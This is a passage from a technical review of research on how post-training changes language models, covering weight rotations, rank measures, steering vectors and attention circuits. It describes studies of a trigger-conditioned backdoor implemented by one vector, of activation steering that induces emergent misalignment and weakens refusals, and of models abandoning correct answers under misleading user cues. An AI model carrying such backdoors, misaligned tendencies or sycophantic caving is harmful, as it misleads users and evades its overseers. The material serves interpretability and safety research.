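A rotation can mix features in ways that rescaling cannot. For example, if W is a 2×2 matrix with U and V equal to the identity, singular values 3 and 1, and α = 1, it sends the input (0, 1) to (0, 1). After a matched rotation by 30 degrees, the middle part becomes a matrix with rows (2.5, 0.87) and (0.87, 1.5), so the same input goes to (0.87, 1.5). A feature in the second dimension now also adds to the first, where later layers may treat it as a different feature. Changing the gains could not do this here, because gains multiply the entries of W and the relevant entry is zero.

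He and Cao conclude that post-training only rotates directions formed in pretraining, and that it therefore depends on abilities acquired in pretraining. The rotations alone can't support this, because U is an orthogonal matrix, and some rotation (with a reflection if necessary) turns any orthogonal matrix into any other of the same size, even one from an unrelated model. The match between the two rotations does need explaining.

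A small update of any kind would produce some matching. Suppose training adds a small matrix E to W, and let eᵢⱼ = uᵢ·(E vⱼ). Let a be the amount by which output direction uⱼ tilts toward uᵢ, and b the amount by which input direction vⱼ tilts toward vᵢ. To a first approximation,

a + b = (eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ) / (σⱼ − σᵢ)

a − b = (eᵢⱼ − eⱼᵢ) / (σⱼ + σᵢ)

Large matrices have many singular values close together, so the first denominator is often tiny while the second is not. If two singular values are 1 and 1.02, with eᵢⱼ = 0.003 and eⱼᵢ = 0.001, both directions tilt by about 0.1 and the tilts differ by only 0.001. This holds whether E comes from instruction tuning or is random.

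For comparison, He and Cao used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture as the math model but different pretraining data, and found no common scaling factor between the two. But *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found that the difference between these models' weights is about as large as the weights themselves, while the updates in seven released instruct models were 1% to 13% of the weights' size. He and Cao also measured how far each rotation was from no rotation, to check that the match didn't simply reflect too little training, but only a comparison with a random update of the same size as the real one would show how much of the pattern is specific to post-training.

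### A random update of the same size

Altaf ran such a control for a related claim. Wu and colleagues (2025) had compared base and post-trained Llama and Qwen3 models by the effective rank of each weight matrix, a measure of how many directions the matrix uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / (sum of all singular values)

For singular values 3 and 1, q is 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75 out of a possible 2. Wu and colleagues found that post-training left the effective rank almost unchanged, at about 85% of its maximum, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial.

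Altaf added random noise to every attention and MLP matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, matching the size of the real post-training update to each matrix. One version of the noise also had the same singular values as the real update, but in random directions. The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the average change in effective rank, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

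| Update added to the base model | GSM8K | Change in effective rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | – | 18.1 |
| Random | 4.1% | 0.50% | 33.1 |
| Random directions, real singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% | 33.1 |
| Real post-training | 64.5% | 0.13% | 50.1 |

A second random draw gave 4.8%. The random and real updates all change the effective rank by no more than half a percent, although the random ones destroy the model's arithmetic and the real ones produce a working assistant. This is partly because an update can't move any singular value by more than the update's own largest singular value, so a small update barely changes the large singular values that dominate the measure. The effective rank also doesn't depend on directions. In the rotation example, the matrix has singular values 3 and 1 before and after, so its effective rank stays at exactly 1.75 while its outputs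 change. Altaf notes that these results don't show that post-training is deep, only that the question can't be settled with effective rank.

The base score also depends heavily on prompting. Altaf gave the base model eight worked examples, and it reached 59.5%, so post-training added only five points. This supports the suspicion that near-zero base scores, such as the 0.63% of the larger but older Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflect format more than ability.

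The stable rank of a fine-tuning update is also a poor signature of alignment. It is the sum of the update's squared singular values divided by the largest one squared, so it is low when a few directions dominate. Altaf fine-tuned two small models separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code and Wikipedia text with its words scrambled. All the updates had far lower stable rank than noise, but instruction tuning didn't stand out from Wikipedia or code, and the scrambled text gave the lowest stable rank.

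Altaf used a stricter control for preference tuning. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on 10,000 pairs of replies, then repeated the training after swapping the better and worse reply in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no net preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the model trained on the real data favored the better reply 65% of the time, and the control did so 51% of the time. The two weight updates still had nearly the same stable rank (0.053 for the real run and 0.055 for the control, against 0.436 for noise). The strongest directions of the real update also overlapped with those of the control about as much as with those of a second real run (0.27 against 0.28). At this signal strength, the overall shape of a weight update therefore gives almost no information about what the model learned. The preference signal was modest, though, and a stronger one might produce a visible difference.

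### How far the normalization gains move

Weight comparisons usually leave out the normalization gains because there are so few of them. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a comparison of three Qwen3-14B variants with their base model. All three variants were trained on math, two by supervised training on a teacher's solutions and one by reinforcement learning. About 98% of all parameters had changed in each variant, but only 55.23% of the normalization parameters had. Bai and colleagues conclude that normalization layers change much less than other parts of the model.

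This is weak evidence that post-training leaves the gains unchanged, because a count of changed parameters doesn't measure how far they moved. Storage precision may explain much of the difference. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, and Altaf found that rounding to this format can erase small updates. Neighboring numbers in this format are 0.0078 apart just above 1, but 0.00006 apart near 0.01. Gains are often around 1 or larger and most matrix weights are much smaller, so rounding would hide a change in a gain that would show up in a matrix weight.

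It is also odd that the share for normalization is 55.23% in all three variants and that the total size of the change is nearly the same (29,462, 29,034 and 29,134), although the learning rate for supervised training was 50 times that for reinforcement learning. We would expect this if all three comparisons contained the same large difference, for instance because the reference model was not the checkpoint from which training started. Such mistakes are easy to make. Altaf found that the weights of one released OLMo 2 model had a cosine similarity of 0 with those of its supposed base model, even though the stable rank of the difference between them was typical of a fine-tuning update.

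In BERT, ValizadehAslani and Liang found the opposite ordering, with the output LayerNorm usually moving the most per parameter. There seems to be no reliable measurement of how far the gains move in a modern decoder. If they hardly move during full fine-tuning, that would not contradict the success of gain-only training, since full fine-tuning can get the same effect by changing the matrices that follow.

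### Preference tuning as one fixed direction

If post-training acted like an added bias vector, it would shift the activations of every input by about the same amount in the same direction. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, report an argument by Raina and colleagues (2025) that DPO does roughly this. Let h(x) be the final hidden state for prompt x, and let e⁺ and e⁻ be the unembedding rows of the first token of the better and the worse reply. The normalizing term of the softmax cancels in the comparison, so

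log p(better token) − log p(worse token) = h(x) · (e⁺ − e⁻)

The most direct way to widen the gap is to move h(x) along e⁺ − e⁻. If this direction were about the same for all training examples, then the trained model's state would be

h_DPO(x) ≈ h(x) + α d

for one fixed direction d, which is a constant shift.

The condition is demanding because different pairs of replies can give different directions. One pair may differ first in "Sure" against "Sorry", and another in "First" against "The". Jafari and colleagues point out that the identity doesn't imply a common direction, which requires a further approximation. The identity also holds only at the position where the two replies first diverge, because after that they are different texts. A shift at the end of the network that was identical for every input could only favor or disfavor the same words everywhere, like a last-layer bias vector.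 Preference tuning that changes how a model structures an argument must therefore do more than add such a shift.

Jafari and colleagues use the account mainly to motivate their own method, which changes the four attention matrices of each layer through low-rank adapters so that the shift can depend on the context. Their method beat the reference methods on most of their benchmarks. But on AxBench the reference was a written prompt, so the advantage there doesn't show what a constant vector lacks. Measuring the shift token by token in a fine-tuned model is a more informative test, which researchers have done for narrower kinds of training.

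### Single vectors behind narrow fine-tuning

In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model acts on a conclusion that no training example states. For example, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities can then name the city and answer questions about it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in Google's Gemma 3 12B, using a LoRA on the MLP output of a single layer. They compared the vectors the LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between these vectors were almost always near 1 in absolute value, so the LoRA had learned to add multiples of one direction.

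On its own, this would be modest evidence. Gröger and colleagues found in a control that even a LoRA with random weights moved different inputs in similar directions. Taking absolute values also hides differences in sign, and the size of the addition may vary between tokens. A stronger test is to replace the LoRA with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues first tried vectors extracted from the LoRA, which worked but generalized less well. They also trained vectors from scratch, and these did as well as the LoRA or better on every task except one with a backdoor. They suggest that the model already represents the concept, such as caution or a particular city, and that training finds a vector that points the model toward it.

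Wang and colleagues added the constant vector only at the tokens of the code name for the anonymized cities and functions, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk tasks. The vector for a code name had a low cosine similarity with the obvious choice, the difference between the activations for the real concept and for the code name. Training runs with different random seeds also produced dissimilar vectors. This again shows that different vectors can have the same effect, as in the math experiments by Vakada and colleagues.

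The backdoor task asked for risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise. A constant vector reached about 100% accuracy on new examples of the task, even though it is the same whether or not the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries so that they attend to the trigger, whose value vector happens to push toward risk. When they restored the original queries at every layer, the backdoor stopped working. So a constant shift in activations can produce conditional behavior by changing what a frozen network attends to. In the models of Cheng and colleagues, steering vectors barely affected attention patterns, so constant vectors evidently don't all work the same way. The actual test of out-of-context reasoning was whether the backdoored model could report that it had a backdoor. It failed this test, as did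 the LoRA.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to models trained to write insecure code and to play a game in which they must get the other player to say a certain word. Again, a single vector could recover behavior learned in fine-tuning.

Models trained to write insecure code also behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the average shift in activations from fine-tuning is enough to cause this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code with a LoRA, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then added these averages to the original model's activations while it read a prompt and wrote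 the first tokens of its reply.

The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and overall it gave them more often than the fine-tuned model. The original model gave almost none. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had a similar effect. The steered model's harmful answers also contained less stray code than the fine-tuned model's. The average shift may account for the general misbehavior, while the changes that vary with the input may account for more of the habit of writing code.

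The result is harder to interpret than it looks because Cao and colleagues multiplied the vectors by three. They tested the effect of moving a model three times as far along the average direction as fine-tuning did, not the effect of the average shift itself. Misalignment rose with strength at first, then fell as the output degenerated. The original model had also already been post-trained for safety, so the vector may have weakened its refusals rather than given it a new harmful tendency.

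All these experiments trained models on narrow data, usually through a LoRA. One vector might well capture the effect of training on a task that teaches one idea. Full post-training teaches many things at once, and we can learn little from a single average shift about how much of the change varies with the input.

### A pretrained circuit for misleading cues

Another approach is to pick one behavior and trace which parts of the network produce it before and after post-training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied "caving", their term for when a model abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after a misleading cue, such as a user adding "I think the answer is B." They examined six model families, two of which, Tulu 3 (built on Llama-3.1-8B) and OLMo 2, have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training.

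Gupta and colleagues found that four types of cue act largely through the same attention heads. In three of the five models they examined for this, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. If alignment training had created these heads, replacing their weights in an aligned model with the base model's should stop it from giving in to the cues. Copying the query and output weights barely changed this behavior.

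The prompt format had hidden the circuit in base models. Most base models often cave when they read a question as plain text. In a chat format, four of six rarely answer correctly even without a cue, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When Gupta and colleagues tested all models in chat format, post-training appeared to increase caving in four of them, but in plain text this increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

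A little training was enough to activate the heads in chat format. A LoRA trained on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no misleading cues, made Llama-3.1-8B give in to such cues as often as the version of Tulu 3 trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of those changed answers. With no training, eight ordinary dialogue turns in the prompt raised the rate at which the base model gave in from 22% to 69%. In a separate comparison, the same texts written as question-and-answer pairs without chat roles did not make the cue more effective.

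Adding a constant shift to a base model's activations could also make it cave to a cue. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference in activations between the instruction-tuned and base models at one early layer and added it to the base model. The shifted model caved on 87% of prompts, compared with 78% for the instruction-tuned model, and adding a random direction had no such effect. But the shift did not reproduce the instruction-tuned model's accuracy. Without a cue, the shifted model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the instruction-tuned model.

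Reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the models from before and after this stage in six middle layers. This moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to suggested answers. In OLMo 2, swapping only the queries moved the models more than half of the way. This is strong evidence of re-gating, because each model still used its own weights for everything except choosing what to attend to.

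In Tulu 3, swapping some random sets of six layers shifted the behavior just as much, and the experiment failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included the layer with the most important head further along the circuit. Twenty new random sets per model that avoided that layer all shifted the behavior by less than 30%. The circuit also plays only a modest role in free-form answers, and Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training didn't build this circuit. Caving is a side effect of assistant training, so its origin in pretraining is weaker evidence about the abilities that post-training is meant to teach.

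### Instruction following in sparse neurons

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one of those abilities and concluded that post-training writes it into the weights of a small set of MLP neurons. They object to relying on activations alone because a head can be essential for passing on a signal that post-training created elsewhere. Restoring that head's activation would not show where the weights changed.

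Their method replaces the weights of a single head or neuron in a base model with those of the instruction-tuned version and leaves the input unchanged. To measure the effect, they compute an instruction direction, which is the average difference between the tuned model's activations with and without an instruction such as "use only capital letters". They check how much closer the patched base model's activations come to that direction. They test six types of instruction from IFEval in three sizes of Llama.

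Activation patching selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching selected mostly neurons in the early layers. Tests on the capital-letters task suggest why. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons feed the 20 most important heads. For the best-matching head in Llama-3.2-3B, weight patching had independently found 54% of the neurons feeding it, on average. MLP weights had also changed more than attention weights, although the noise controls show that such averages prove little.

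In these models, each neuron has two sets of input weights, one of which acts as a gate, and a set of output weights that determines what it adds to the residual stream. Restoring both input sets together recovered the most, so post-training seems to have mainly changed when and how strongly the neurons respond. This resembles re-gating, but new input weights can also make a neuron respond to a different direction, which an added bias vector cannot do.

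In one test, Sun and colleagues restored 2,000 neurons at once, which is sparse only in a relative sense. In Llama-3.2-3B, each neuron has 9,216 weights, so 2,000 neurons have 18.4 million, over 200 times as many as one bias vector per layer. The neurons worked best on the instruction type for which the researchers had selected them, as we would expect if post-training taught separate skills rather than making one general change. Sun and colleagues chose the six instruction types because a single direction could steer the model on each of them, and the directions for the rest of IFEval were too weak to use. This selection favors behaviors that a constant shift can produce, and it suggests that a constant shift is not enough for many instructions.

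The two papers disagree less than their conclusions imply. Both groups copied the heads' query and output weights from one model to the other, in opposite directions, and found that these weights account for little of the difference between the models. Gupta and colleagues also report that copying the instruction-tuned model's early layers into the base model increases caving, which is consistent with the early neurons Sun and colleagues reported. So the heads that route the signal may come from pretraining, with post-training changing the input they receive.

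That change could be re-gating, in which the early neurons respond to the same inputs at different thresholds, or it could be new computation. One test would be to keep their base-model weights and train only 2,000 thresholds, one for each neuron. If this recovered as much instruction following as restoring all 18.4 million weights, moving thresholds would be enough to explain the change. If it recovered much less, the neurons would have had to learn to respond to something new.
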